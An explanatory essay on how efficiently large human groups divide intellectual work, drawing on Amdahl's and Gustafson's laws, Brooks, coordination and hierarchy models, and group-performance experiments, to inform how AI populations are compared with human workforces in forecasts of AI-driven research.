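# Do large human groups scale efficiently, and how should AI populations be compared with the human workforce?

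## The question and how parallel efficiency is measured

Parallel efficiency is the share of individual capacity that workers keep when many of them work at once. Computer engineers use the measure for machines with many processors, and the same arithmetic applies to a laboratory, a software company or a scientific field. At an efficiency of 1, a thousand workers finish a job in a thousandth of the time that one worker needs. Groups of people usually fall short of that in intellectual work because they have to divide the job, explain things to each other, wait for each other's results and sometimes duplicate work. Developers of artificial intelligence can also run many instances of one AI model at once. Each running instance is an AI copy, and the copies together make up an AI population. The size of the human shortfall matters for estimating what an AI population could accomplish, because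 people tend to compare the population with some number of human workers and need an accurate estimate of how much that many humans get done together.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that how well an AI could compete with the whole human population depends partly on how close large groups of people come to "the ideal efficiency for parallelism". He thought it plain that not all of humanity's brainpower reaches a problem, so having much less computing power than all human brains combined would not necessarily stop a machine from rivalling humanity. The combined total is roughly 10²⁶ operations per second, assuming seven billion people with 100 billion neurons each, a thousand synapses per neuron and about a hundred firings a second. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of about ordinary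 size, so that much neural hardware should be capable of at least what seven billion telepathic von Neumanns could do, and actual civilization falls short of that.

His list of reasons for the gap mixes several kinds of loss. People pass on ideas by speech, so every listener has to rebuild the thought in their own head, and this loss does come from working in groups. But sleep would reduce a scientist's output just as much if they worked entirely alone, and the fact that most humans are not scientists has to do with how a society allocates its people. Parallel efficiency covers only the losses from working in groups, so anyone who multiplies all the losses together and calls the product "poor scaling" will blame group size for losses it doesn't cause.

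If large human groups scale well, an AI population must match something like the full combined work of billions of people to rival humanity. If they scale badly, humanity's effective workforce is far smaller than its headcount, and a much smaller AI population may be enough, unless AI copies scale badly too. Yudkowsky pointed out that if research is hard to divide because discoveries build on earlier ones, AIs that spread onto more hardware will scale little better than human scientists do. He attributed most of humans' loss of efficiency to their institutions, citing mainly the history of science, but also a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of online voters. A low figure for human efficiency therefore doesn't settle the comparison unless we also know its cause. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report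 for the research institute Epoch AI, Phil Trammell (2026) called the relevant quantity an important empirical one that researchers have barely studied.

### Speed-up, efficiency and two kinds of scaling

Speed-up is the time one worker needs for a task divided by the time N workers need for the same task. If one painter needs twelve days to paint a house and four painters need four days, the speed-up is 3. Parallel efficiency is the speed-up divided by the number of workers, here 3/4, or 75%. Comparing total labor gives the same figure, since the lone painter used twelve painter-days and the team used sixteen, and 12/16 is 75%. The other quarter of the team's time went into moving ladders, waiting for walls to dry and deciding who paints which room.

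In fixed-problem scaling, which computer scientists call strong scaling, more workers join the same problem. If extra cooks help with one dinner for eight, the second helps a good deal, but the tenth mostly gets in the way, and the roast takes just as long however many cooks there are. In growing-problem scaling, or weak scaling, the amount of work grows with the number of workers. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of groups that outperform individuals, gives the example of therapists. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, but each patient still takes just as long to recover.

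Gene Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, made the classic argument about fixed problems. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs went to what he called housekeeping, the management of data, and this work appeared to be sequential. A dedicated machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. Overhead alone would therefore hold throughput to five to seven times that of a sequential machine, however many processors worked on the rest. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name, Amdahl's law, is

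speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

where s is the share of a lone worker's time that goes into steps no one can divide, and N is the number of workers.

*Scalability strong and weak scaling* (2018), a guide from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, works through a job that takes one processor 20 hours, including one hour of work that can't be divided (s = 0.05). Nineteen processors finish the other 19 hours of work in one hour, so the job takes two hours, for a speed-up of 10 and an efficiency of 53%. A thousand processors take a little over an hour, for a speed-up of 19.6 and an efficiency of 2%. No number of processors can push the speed-up past 20. Efficiency falls even without wasted effort or miscommunication, because the other processors are idle during the indivisible hour, as assistants would be while one person drafts an outline.

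In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), John Gustafson argued that engineers had drawn far too pessimistic a conclusion from this. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories on a machine with 1,024 processors, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only 91 when 1% of the work is sequential. His group ran three engineering programs with sequential shares between 0.4% and 0.8%. The formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for these programs, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021 because it made the problems larger. Gustafson pointed out that people who get a bigger machine usually simulate the same beam or wave on a finer grid, rather than run the old problem in less time, and that the sequential part takes about as long as before.

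Both men can be right because one asks how much sooner a fixed job finishes and the other asks how much more work gets done in the same time. In the 20-hour example, if each of a thousand processors gets its own 19 hours of divisible work and the one indivisible hour stays the same, the enlarged job still takes 20 hours. A single processor would need 19,001 hours for it, so the speed-up is 950 and the efficiency is 95%. Amdahl's formula gives the same speed-up for the enlarged job, in which the indivisible hour is only one part in 19,001 of the work.

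Measurements show the same gap on a smaller scale. KTH timed a program that draws a fractal image, first with one thread (a single stream of instructions) and then with up to 24. When the image stayed the same size, 24 threads cut the time from 3.93 seconds to 0.26, an efficiency of 63%. When the image grew 24-fold along with the threads, the time rose only from 3.94 seconds to 4.38, an efficiency of 90%. The program has no single efficiency, because the result depends on whether the image grows with the number of threads.

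The same is true of human work, and people arguing about it often switch from one kind of scaling to the other. Doubling the number of mathematicians might well double the number of theorems proved but barely speed up the proof of any particular conjecture. Someone who claims that an AI population equals a research field could mean that it would produce as many results in a year, or that it would reach one specific result just as soon. The second is usually harder to achieve by adding copies.

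### Where the losses come from

Amdahl's formula contains a single source of loss, the part of a task that cannot be divided. A broader idea is serial depth, the longest chain of steps in a task that must be done one after another. Yudkowsky's example is that nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also notes that the chip maker Intel had not doubled its research staff to release new generations of chips twice as fast, though it could have afforded to. He took this as a sign that Intel expected its largest gains from discoveries that depend on earlier ones.

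A second source is coordination, the effort that goes into dividing the work, communicating and combining results. University of Virginia Research Computing's *Parallel Performance Analysis*, a teaching text, adds a term for it. The time that N workers need is then the indivisible part, plus the divisible part divided by N, plus an overhead that grows with N. Adding a worker can therefore make the job take longer, which never happens in Amdahl's formula. Suppose that the 20-hour job needs one minute of coordination per worker because a single organizer briefs everyone in turn. The best team then has 34 members and finishes in just over two hours. A team of a thousand takes almost 18 hours, close to the 20 hours that one worker would need alone.

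The third source is duplication, where several workers do the same thing and only the first result has value. It reduces efficiency more in research than in most other work. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing, where doubling all the labor, machines and land in a factory at least doubles output, because the same process can be run twice. If two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the paper is worth next to nothing. Gustafson's argument is therefore less reassuring for research. A tenth therapist can treat a tenth patient, but a tenth research team adds something only if it finds a different question, and someone has to make sure that it does.

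### The parallel exponent

Economists and AI forecasters often combine all these losses into one number, the parallel exponent λ (lambda). In this model, N workers make progress as fast as one worker sped up by a factor of N^λ, so their efficiency is N^λ / N. There is no loss at λ = 1, and the loss, which forecasters call the parallelization penalty, grows as λ falls.

At λ = 0.5, the speed-up is the square root of the number of workers. A thousand workers equal one worker sped up by √1,000, or about 32 times, so the efficiency is 32/1,000, or about 3%. The table gives the speed-up for other values of λ.

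| Workers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 32 |

The choice of λ changes the answer by a factor of about six at most for a team of ten, but by a factor of more than 30,000 for a population of a million. Even a small disagreement about λ can therefore greatly change estimates of what a large AI population could do.

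The next worker's contribution differs from the average worker's. With a thousand workers and λ = 0.5, the average member contributes about 3.2% of what a lone worker would, while the 1,001st member adds only 1.6%. Under this rule the next worker always adds about λ times the average, so output per head overstates the benefit of hiring. A field can still owe much of its output to its size even when new recruits add little.

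The same distinction affects what an estimate of λ can support. If λ = 0.4, a laboratory that grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 should become 2.5 times as fast, which few people would find strange. Extended down to a single researcher, the same exponent implies that those 1,000 researchers are equal to one colleague of average skill who works 16 times as fast, which is much harder to believe. Evidence from growing laboratories can bear on the first claim, but the second extends the curve to a team of one, which no such evidence covers.

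λ also need not stay constant as a group grows, and Amdahl's law implies that it falls. In the 20-hour job, the exponent for the effect of slightly enlarging the team equals the share of elapsed time spent on the divisible part. It is 0.95 for one worker, 0.5 for nineteen and about 0.02 for a thousand. Trammell argues similarly against the usual growth models, in which each doubling of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He imagines people trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers joined them, productivity would not double in ten minutes, because people have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how fast AI might drive technological change, suggests that a rapidly growing population of AI researchers might take the most divisible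 tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to divide.

These arguments are reasons not to apply an exponent estimated from a field of thousands to a population of millions. They do not show where the ceiling is, and better tools can raise it by letting more people work in parallel. Trammell himself thinks that in the past such tools generally improved fast enough that the lack of researchers was the tighter limit.

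Measuring λ is hard even within the range that history covers. Growth economists use an idea production function, an equation that links the rate of technological progress to research effort and the existing level of technology. In the version that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts, technology in a steady state grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The essay takes research effort to grow by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. Those figures fit a λ of 1 if β is 3.2, or a λ of 0.5 if β is 1.6. We therefore cannot determine from steady growth alone whether researchers divide the work perfectly and ideas get harder to find quickly, or researchers get in each other's way and ideas get harder to find slowly.

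### Why one worker makes an awkward baseline

Every definition so far starts from what one worker would do alone. That is reasonable for processors, which are interchangeable, but it causes problems when the workers are people. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the economist Adam Smith described a small pin factory where ten men divided about eighteen operations among themselves, such as drawing out the wire, straightening it and cutting it. Together they made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty pins a day, and perhaps not even one.

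If the lone man makes twenty pins, these definitions give the ten a speed-up of 2,400, a parallel efficiency of 240 and an exponent λ of about 3.4. An efficiency of 240 looks absurd when 1 is supposed to be the ideal. It is so high because Smith's lone man lacks the training and machinery of the ten, so the ratio measures skill and equipment as well as teamwork. If he had the machines and years of practice in all eighteen operations, the efficiency would fall a long way. It would probably stay above 1, since he would still lose time switching tools and could hardly become as quick at eighteen motions as a specialist is at one or two.

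Computing has a mild version of the same effect. University of Virginia Research Computing explains that measured speed-up sometimes exceeds the number of processors, commonly because each processor's smaller piece of the problem fits into its cache, a small and very fast memory. The remedy is to compare the parallel program with the best sequential program available. Human groups have no equally clear baseline, because the best possible lone worker would have mastered every specialty in the group, and for most modern work no such person exists.

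Some products have no single-worker baseline. AI Impacts notes that a hospital performs many more kinds of procedure than any one person in it could. The survey also cites *I, Pencil*, an essay about how many separate skills go into making one pencil. When a single worker would never finish, the speed-up is infinite or meaningless, and so is any efficiency derived from it. Much of today's research is work that one person would never finish.

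The parallel exponent also has a problem of its own, because it compares the group with one person sped up many times over, and faster thinking does not always help much. Yudkowsky thinks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be more frustrated by limited telescope time. He also observed that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers, rather than instruments, are the limit in those fields. An estimate of λ should therefore state whether equipment such as telescopes or computers increases with the number of people. Without that increase, a group that would otherwise look efficient will look badly coordinated.

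Researchers can measure parallel efficiency without comparing a group with a single worker. They can start with a team that can already do the job and estimate how much faster a team ten times as large would be. Psychologists often use a nominal group instead. They pool the results of people who worked alone and compare them with the results of a real group of the same size, to isolate how much working together raises or lowers performance. AI populations can also be measured in worker-equivalents, the number of human workers whose output on a given kind of task the population matches. This measure doesn't require guessing what one person could do alone, but it applies only to that kind of task. An AI population that equals a thousand people at checking proofs may equal far fewer at choosing which theorem to prove.

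## What theories of coordination predict

An AI population could match a thousand people at checking proofs but far fewer at choosing which theorems to prove, because the two jobs lose time in different ways. Proof checkers can work independently, but choosing a theorem takes one decision that draws on what everybody knows. Computer scientists, economists and statisticians have modelled such losses separately, mostly for machines or firms. Their formulas differ on whether the output of a large group stays proportional to the number of workers, levels off, or peaks and then falls.

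### Communication

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks (1975) argued that managers are wrong to measure a job in man-months, which treats ten people working for one month as equivalent to one person working for ten. The two are equivalent only if workers can divide the task without talking to each other, as when they pick cotton. Otherwise, training and communication add to the work. Training grows in proportion to the number of workers. If every part of the job also has to fit every other part, the number of pairs who must talk is N(N − 1)/2 for N workers, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred.

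Adding people to a late project may save no time. Brooks imagined three people who have four months to do a 12 man-month job and take two months to finish the first quarter of it. Nine man-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two work, which leaves seven man-months. Dividing the job among five people instead of three also wastes some finished work and lengthens testing, so the five start the last month with substantially more than seven man-months to do. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if the manager had added nobody.

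Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, set out a formula that adds the cost of pairs to Amdahl's law. He calls it the universal scalability law. Output relative to a single worker is

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)),

where σ is the share of the job that no one can divide and κ is the time each worker spends on each colleague, as a share of the time a lone worker would need for the whole job. With κ = 0 the formula is Amdahl's law.

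With σ = 0.02 and κ = 0.0001, a job that takes one person 2,000 hours, about a working year, includes 40 hours of work that cannot be divided, during which everyone else waits. The other 1,960 hours are split evenly among the team, and each member spends 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, talking with each colleague. A team of 99 therefore needs 40 + 19.8 + 19.6 hours, or about 79, which makes it 25 times as fast as one person. This is the fastest team size, given by √((1 − σ)/κ), and at this size members spend about as much time talking as doing the divisible work. A team of a thousand needs 242 hours, 200 of them for conversation, and is slightly slower than a team of ten.

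Twelve minutes per colleague is very little, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone talks to everyone. If each person deals with only ten colleagues however large the group is, talking takes two hours per person, and the speed-up climbs towards 48 and never falls. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) proposes a formula of this milder kind for teams of AI agents. Coordination leaves only a fraction E of each agent's work, so N agents count as N × E in Amdahl's law. If 5% of the job is indivisible and E is 0.5, a thousand agents are 19.3 times as fast as one, compared with 19.6 times if E were 1. When a large team is near its maximum speed-up, a constant amount of coordination per member barely slows it, but an amount per member that grows with the team can cancel the whole gain.

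Gunther likened the pairwise term to Brooks's argument, with people in place of processors, but for people it remains an analogy. Analysts estimate σ and κ by fitting the curve to the measured performance of a computer system, which often does slow down when many processors change the same data. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) notes that researchers other than Gunther have largely ignored the region beyond the peak. That region would be hard to observe in human groups, since few managers would keep hiring long after output had begun to fall.

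### Combining results in a hierarchy

Most organizations have people report upwards so that not everyone has to talk to everyone else. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models managers as information processors of limited capacity, and judges an organization by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision. Suppose a firm wants to find the best of M project proposals, and a manager can assess one proposal per hour. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) describes Radner's fastest hierarchy for this task. Each of N managers first assesses M/N proposals and keeps the best. The managers then pair off, and one in each pair passes their favorite to the other, who keeps the better of the two. Each one-hour round halves the number of favorites, so it takes log₂N rounds (the number of times N can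 be halved before reaching 1) to find the winner, and M/N + log₂N hours in total.

A lone manager needs 1,024 hours for 1,024 proposals. With 32 managers the job takes 32 + 5 = 37 hours, an efficiency of 86%. With 1,024 managers it takes 1 + 10 = 11 hours, so the speed-up is 93 and the efficiency only 9%. The logarithmic term greatly reduces efficiency only when there are so many managers that each has few proposals to read. With about a million proposals, the same 1,024 managers would take 1,034 hours, an efficiency of 99%.

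Comparing the favorites in pairs saves a great deal of time. If one boss compares all of them instead, N managers need M/(N − 1) + N − 1 hours to choose among M proposals. For 1,024 proposals, the fastest such organization has 33 managers and needs 64 hours, while one with 1,024 managers takes as long as a manager working alone.

Radner's shortcut requires a task whose partial results can be combined as easily as the raw inputs. If two people each pick the best proposal from half of a pile, the better of their picks is the best in the whole pile, so a manager can treat a colleague's pick like any other proposal. Totals and averages have a similar property. A historical explanation or an aircraft design may not, because joining two halves can take more thought than producing either. In the extreme case where nobody can condense anything, whoever does the last merger has to read everything,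 and the organization is no faster than one person.

Delay also makes information stale. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) studied a firm that keeps forecasting the total of many changing quantities, such as the demand at each of its sales offices. They found that large firms can be less efficient because adding up more figures takes longer, so the total rests on older data. Splitting a large firm into divisions that each work like a small firm doesn't remove this delay, because the divisions' forecasts still have to be added up. Large firms aren't always less efficient, though, because a firm can combine fresh figures from some offices with older ones from others. Using a related model in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, Van Zandt (1994) found that the best size for a firm falls when its environment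 changes faster.

### Specialization against coordination

Adam Smith's ten pin makers produced far more than ten times what one could alone, which none of these formulas allows. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) models this kind of gain. In the model, n equally able people divide up the range of tasks needed to make a product. In a larger team, each person has a narrower range of tasks and so more time to learn and practice each one. Output per person grows as n^θ, where θ measures how strongly learning time raises productivity. The team's total output therefore grows as n^(1+θ), which makes the parallel exponent greater than 1.

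Coordination costs work against the gains from specialization, and Becker and Murphy assume that the cost per member rises with the size of the team. These costs come from misunderstandings and from conflicts of interest. People shirk more when they receive a smaller share of the output, and irreplaceable specialists may hold out for more. The best team size is the one at which another member would add as much to everyone's coordination costs as to everyone's gains from specialization.

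For example, suppose θ is 0.5 and each team member reduces output per person by 5% of a lone worker's gross output. Net output per person is then √n − 0.05n. This is 0.95 for one worker and 3.75 in a team of 25, and it peaks at 5 in a team of 100. In a team of 400, specialization makes each person 20 times as productive, but coordination uses up all of that output.

Ten thousand people should therefore form a hundred teams of a hundred. As the population grows, it adds teams of the same size, and output rises in proportion to headcount as long as there is enough separate work. This is growing-problem scaling again, and it doesn't help a project that needs all ten thousand people on one product. Becker and Murphy's example of historians shows why research often falls between these two cases. A historian who studied only a few years would know them better, but would have to coordinate with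 many others because events run on from one period to the next.

The model also predicts that teams grow as knowledge does. If better general knowledge doubled what specialists produce at every team size, the best team in the example would grow from 100 people to 400. Becker and Murphy note that probably no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% of American physicians in recent years. Growing medical knowledge would explain the increase, but so would easier coordination, for instance through denser cities or the telephone.

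### The longest chain of steps

A group can't finish a project before the longest chain of dependent steps is done, even if communication takes no time or effort. If one worker needs time T₁ and the longest chain takes time T∞, N workers need at least the larger of T₁/N and T∞. For example, suppose a research project takes 100 person-years and its longest chain takes four years. Ten people need at least ten years, while 25 people need at least four, as do a thousand. The speed-up over one worker can't exceed 100/4 = 25.

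The time N workers need also has an upper limit of T₁/N + T∞, as long as nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start. At any moment, either everyone is busy or someone is idle. Everyone can be busy for at most T₁/N in total. Someone is idle only when every available step is already under way, and the longest remaining chain is then getting shorter, so this can last at most T∞ in total. A thousand people would finish the project within 4.1 years if they lost no time to talking. Brooks drew the same distinction for software, where the number of months depends on the sequential constraints and the largest useful staff depends on the number of independent subtasks.

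Serial depth depends on the method as well as the problem. Finding the largest of 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 comparisons. If a worker compares each number with the largest so far, every comparison depends on the one before, so extra workers can't speed it up. A knockout tournament, which Van Zandt uses to explain parallel computation, takes the same number of comparisons but only ten rounds. Workers can do all the comparisons in a round at the same time, so the speed-up can reach 102. A field that finds a better way to split its problems can therefore raise its maximum speed-up without adding people.

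Theorists disagree about which work has to be done in sequence. Trammell's ceiling on parallel research comes from successive rounds of finding, building and testing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models people directing AI agents, treats the novel share of a task as the indivisible share in Amdahl's law, because agents can divide routine subtasks but a human has to think through the new ones. In this model, if a tenth of the work is novel, no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. The paper's simulations check that this limit follows from its assumptions. They can't show that novel work has to be done in sequence, and two people can often think about different new problems at once.

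### Duplication

Suppose a thousand people each choose one of a thousand approaches at random, without knowing what the others chose. Any one of them misses a given approach with probability 0.999, so all thousand miss it with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. On average, the group tries 632 approaches. Another thousand people would raise the average to only 865.

Searches that go on for many rounds lose about as much. Korman and Rodeh showed in *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (2017) that searchers who can't communicate take about twice as long as a coordinated group if every place is equally likely and no searcher repeats their own checks. With M places and N searchers, a coordinated group needs M/(2N) rounds on average. Without coordination, each searcher would find the object at a random point in their own M checks, and the earliest of N random points falls at about M/(N +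 1) on average, nearly twice as late.

*Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh, 2015) considers a search through places listed in order of importance. A lone searcher should work down the list. If a thousand searchers all did so, they would open the same places at the same time and be no faster than one. Their best strategy without communication is to pick at random from a range that widens as the search goes on, which makes them about 250 times as fast as one searcher. For N searchers, the speedup is (N/4)(1 + 1/N)², and Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that no method without communication can beat it.

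Duplication on this scale slows a large group by a factor of two or four, but doubling the group still nearly doubles its speed, so λ stays close to 1. Coordination can therefore speed up the group by at most a factor of four, and a large group that would have to spend more than three quarters of its time dividing up such a list does better without dividing it. Scaling gets worse when approaches run out. If only a hundred are worth trying, a million people can't try more of them than a hundred well-organized people can.

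### The best of many attempts

Repeated attempts at the same task are useful if their quality varies and the group can keep the best one. If results are normally distributed, the best of N independent attempts beats the average by roughly σ√(2 ln N), where σ is now the standard deviation of the results and ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that an attempt lands at least x standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N attempts lies near the level that about one attempt in N reaches, so setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N).

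This estimate is somewhat high. The correct figures are about 1.5 spreads for ten attempts, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. If attempts score 100 on average with a spread of 10 points, the best of ten scores about 115, the best of a thousand 132 and the best of a million 149. The first ten attempts add about 15 points, and the next 999,990 add only about 33 more.

Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that the value of attempts follows a bell curve. If an attempt either succeeds or fails, with one chance in a thousand of success, ten attempts are almost ten times as likely to produce a success as one. If each doubling in value makes an idea only four times as rare, the value of the best of N attempts grows as √N. The distribution could easily differ between mathematical conjectures, drug candidates and business plans.

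Someone must also recognize the best attempt, and this can limit a group more than the number of attempts does. In a knockout tournament among 1,024 attempts, the best one has to win ten comparisons. Schulte and Grüner assume that a manager is equally likely to pick the wrong attempt whichever two are compared. If that error rate is 10%, the best attempt wins all ten comparisons with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

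### Correlated errors

When nobody can check an answer, groups often average their members' estimates, which works well only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose that any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If each estimate has variance V, the average of N estimates has variance V(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, while the average of m independent estimates has variance V/m. Setting these equal shows that the group is worth

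m = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.1, ten people are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand 9.9. No crowd of this kind is worth more than ten, and its typical error never falls below about a third of one person's.

The formula is Amdahl's law with ρ in place of the indivisible share of the work. A crowd whose errors are one tenth shared has the same ceiling as a team with one tenth of its work indivisible. Van Zandt and Radner describe a related effect in firms, which benefit more from pooling many markets when the markets face independent shocks than when the same shock hits them all.

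Correlation does much less harm to a group that keeps its best attempt than to one that averages its attempts. A correlation of ρ between attempts multiplies the gain from best-of-N by √(1 − ρ), a loss of only about 5% when ρ is 0.1, because the attempts still vary almost as much as independent ones. People who think alike can therefore be good at searching for solutions even if their combined forecasts are poor, provided that someone can check what they find.

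### Which tasks each cause governs

| Cause | Tasks where it matters most | What happens as the group grows |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | One product whose parts all affect each other | Output peaks, then falls |
| Hierarchy | Choosing, totalling or summarizing a fixed pile of material | Time falls towards a slowly rising floor |
| Specialization | Products that need many skills | More than proportional gains up to the best team size |
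| Serial depth | Work in which each step needs the last result | A fixed ceiling on speed |
| Duplication | Searches without a shared plan | Proportional gains at a discount, until approaches run out |
| Best-of-N | Repeated attempts that someone can judge | Slow gains under a bell curve, faster ones with a long tail |
| Correlated errors | Forecasts and judgments that no one can check | A ceiling of 1/ρ independent opinions |

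Few of these curves have a constant exponent. In the 2,000-hour job, the exponent for a small increase in team size falls from close to 1 with a single worker to 0.8 with ten, 0.3 with fifty and zero with 99, and it is negative for larger teams. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) points out that Gunther's formula cannot explain the fractional exponents found in cities.

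A mixture of tasks can produce such an exponent even if no single task has it. A field might have many problems, each of which can use workers fully up to some ceiling and not at all beyond it. Suppose the share of problems that can use more than N workers is 1/√N, which is a tenth for a hundred workers and a hundredth for ten thousand. If every problem gets N workers, total output grows roughly as √N, so an economist would measure a λ of about 0.5. This λ would reflect the field's mix of problems more than how well its people cooperate, and it would change if the field took up different problems.

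The causes also trade off against each other, so multiplying seven separate losses would count some twice. A group that talks more duplicates less work, and one that splits into small teams communicates less but has more results to combine. The parameters have to be measured, because the predictions depend on them. If the members of the 2,000-hour team needed seven seconds for each colleague instead of twelve minutes, the best team would have about 990 people instead of 99 and would be about 45 times as fast as one person instead of 25.

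## Experiments with human groups

A formula cannot determine whether dealing with a colleague takes seven seconds or twelve minutes. Experiments come closer, because researchers can give the same task to individuals and to groups drawn at random from the same pool of people. They have done this with groups of two to about thirty people, on tasks ranging from pulling ropes to designing consumer products.

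### Lost effort and lost coordination

Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had people pull on a rope and found that the average pull per person fell as the group grew. Psychologists knew his results only from a brief 1927 report by Moede until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article. A secondhand account, *Critical Article Summary*, gives a pull of 63 kilograms for one person and 248 for a group of eight. Eight people would then pull 3.9 times as hard as one, an efficiency of 49% and a parallel exponent λ of about 0.66. These figures are questionable because the writer of that account also mistakenly believed that Ringelmann never published the study.

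Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann effect*, repeated the experiment with groups of one to six. The average pull per person dropped significantly when a second and a third person joined, but adding a fourth, fifth and sixth made no significant further difference. With a constant λ of 0.66, doubling the group from three to six would have cut the average pull by another fifth. If the loss does level off after three people, each additional person adds about as much as the average member, and extrapolating from the drop between one and three people would greatly underestimate the output of larger groups.

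A group can pull less than the combined individual pulls of its members because members try less hard or because they don't all pull at the same moment. Ingham and colleagues designed their second study to separate these causes. Researchers can do this by having someone pull alone while believing that others are pulling too. If that person pulls less than they would when knowingly alone, they must be making less effort, since there is nobody to fall out of step with. Any further loss in a real group comes from coordination. According to FORRT's textbook chapter *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, people who only believed they were pulling in a group pulled significantly less. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing, and Latané, Williams and Harkins studied it in 1979 with tasks such as shouting and clapping.

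Rope-pulling has no steps that must wait for earlier ones, and the pullers don't have to explain anything to each other. Its losses are therefore weak evidence of how well people can divide intellectual work, though they do show that members of a group may hold back even when the task is trivial to share.

### Ideas and puzzles

Brainstorming experiments use "nominal groups", whose members work alone. Researchers merge the members' lists and count the ideas, excluding duplicates. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) found that groups who brainstormed together produced fewer creative ideas than people who worked separately. Part of the reason may be that only one person can speak at a time. Six people in a one-hour meeting share 60 minutes of talking time, while six people writing alone for an hour have 360 minutes in total.

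Laughlin and colleagues (2006) found the opposite with letters-to-numbers problems, code-breaking tasks in which solvers work out which digit each letter stands for. Small groups did better than the best of an equal number of people working alone. In such problems people can recognize a correct answer when someone explains it, so the group can adopt a correct answer that one member finds. That alone would only make a group as good as its best member. To do better, members must also combine partial deductions or catch each other's mistakes.

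*The Task Space* compares many group tasks within one experiment and shows how much such results depend on the task. The researchers picked 20 tasks from 102 in the literature and built each at three levels of difficulty. They randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in threes or in sixes, and compared each real group with a nominal group of the same size. Groups did better than a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 93% of the 120 group conditions, but better than its best member in only 26%. Depending on the condition, they did from three times worse than the best member to 60% better.

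The relevant percentage depends on whether anyone can tell good work from bad. If someone can, six people could work separately and submit their best attempt, and meeting as a group did no better than that in about three quarters of the conditions. Otherwise, they might as well submit one of their attempts at random, and the group nearly always does better than that.

Neither comparison gives a parallel efficiency, because that requires knowing how long one person would need to match the group's score. A group of six that scores 60% more than the best individual has used six times the labor, but one person might match that score with an extra hour of work, or might never match it.

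Even similar tasks gave different results. Making words from a set of letters and writing advertisements both count as idea generation in a standard classification, but groups beat the best individual only at making words. The researchers found that the advantage of groups on creative tasks depends on whether people can verify the answers. This fits Laughlin's result and is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from any single experiment on group performance.

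### More complicated tasks

Laboratory tasks tend to be simple, which may put groups at a disadvantage. A simple task leaves little work to divide, but the members still have to agree on an answer. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested this by varying the complexity of a single task. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to make the students as satisfied as possible while following certain rules. For example, students A and J could not share a room or have adjacent rooms. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task harder without changing the kind of task.

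Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complicated versions of the task, but not on simple versions. *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, a University of Pennsylvania summary from the laboratory of two of the researchers, adds that the groups' solutions got worse as the task grew more complicated, but their gain in speed outweighed the loss in quality.

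"Efficient" here means producing good solutions for the time taken, regardless of the number of people. A group that is as fast as its fastest member has a speed-up of 1 over that person, so a group of three would have a parallel efficiency of a third. Its efficiency would be higher if measured against an average member. The experiment therefore supports the claim that groups do better relative to individuals as tasks become more complicated, but it doesn't show that groups keep most of their members' individual capacity.

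The effect of complexity also varies by task. In *The Task Space*, groups again pulled further ahead of the average individual as the room-assignment task became more complicated, though they did not beat the best individual. In Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions, harder versions reduced the groups' advantage. More rules in the room-assignment task give group members more work to divide and check, whereas a faster game mostly leaves them less time to decide who hits what.

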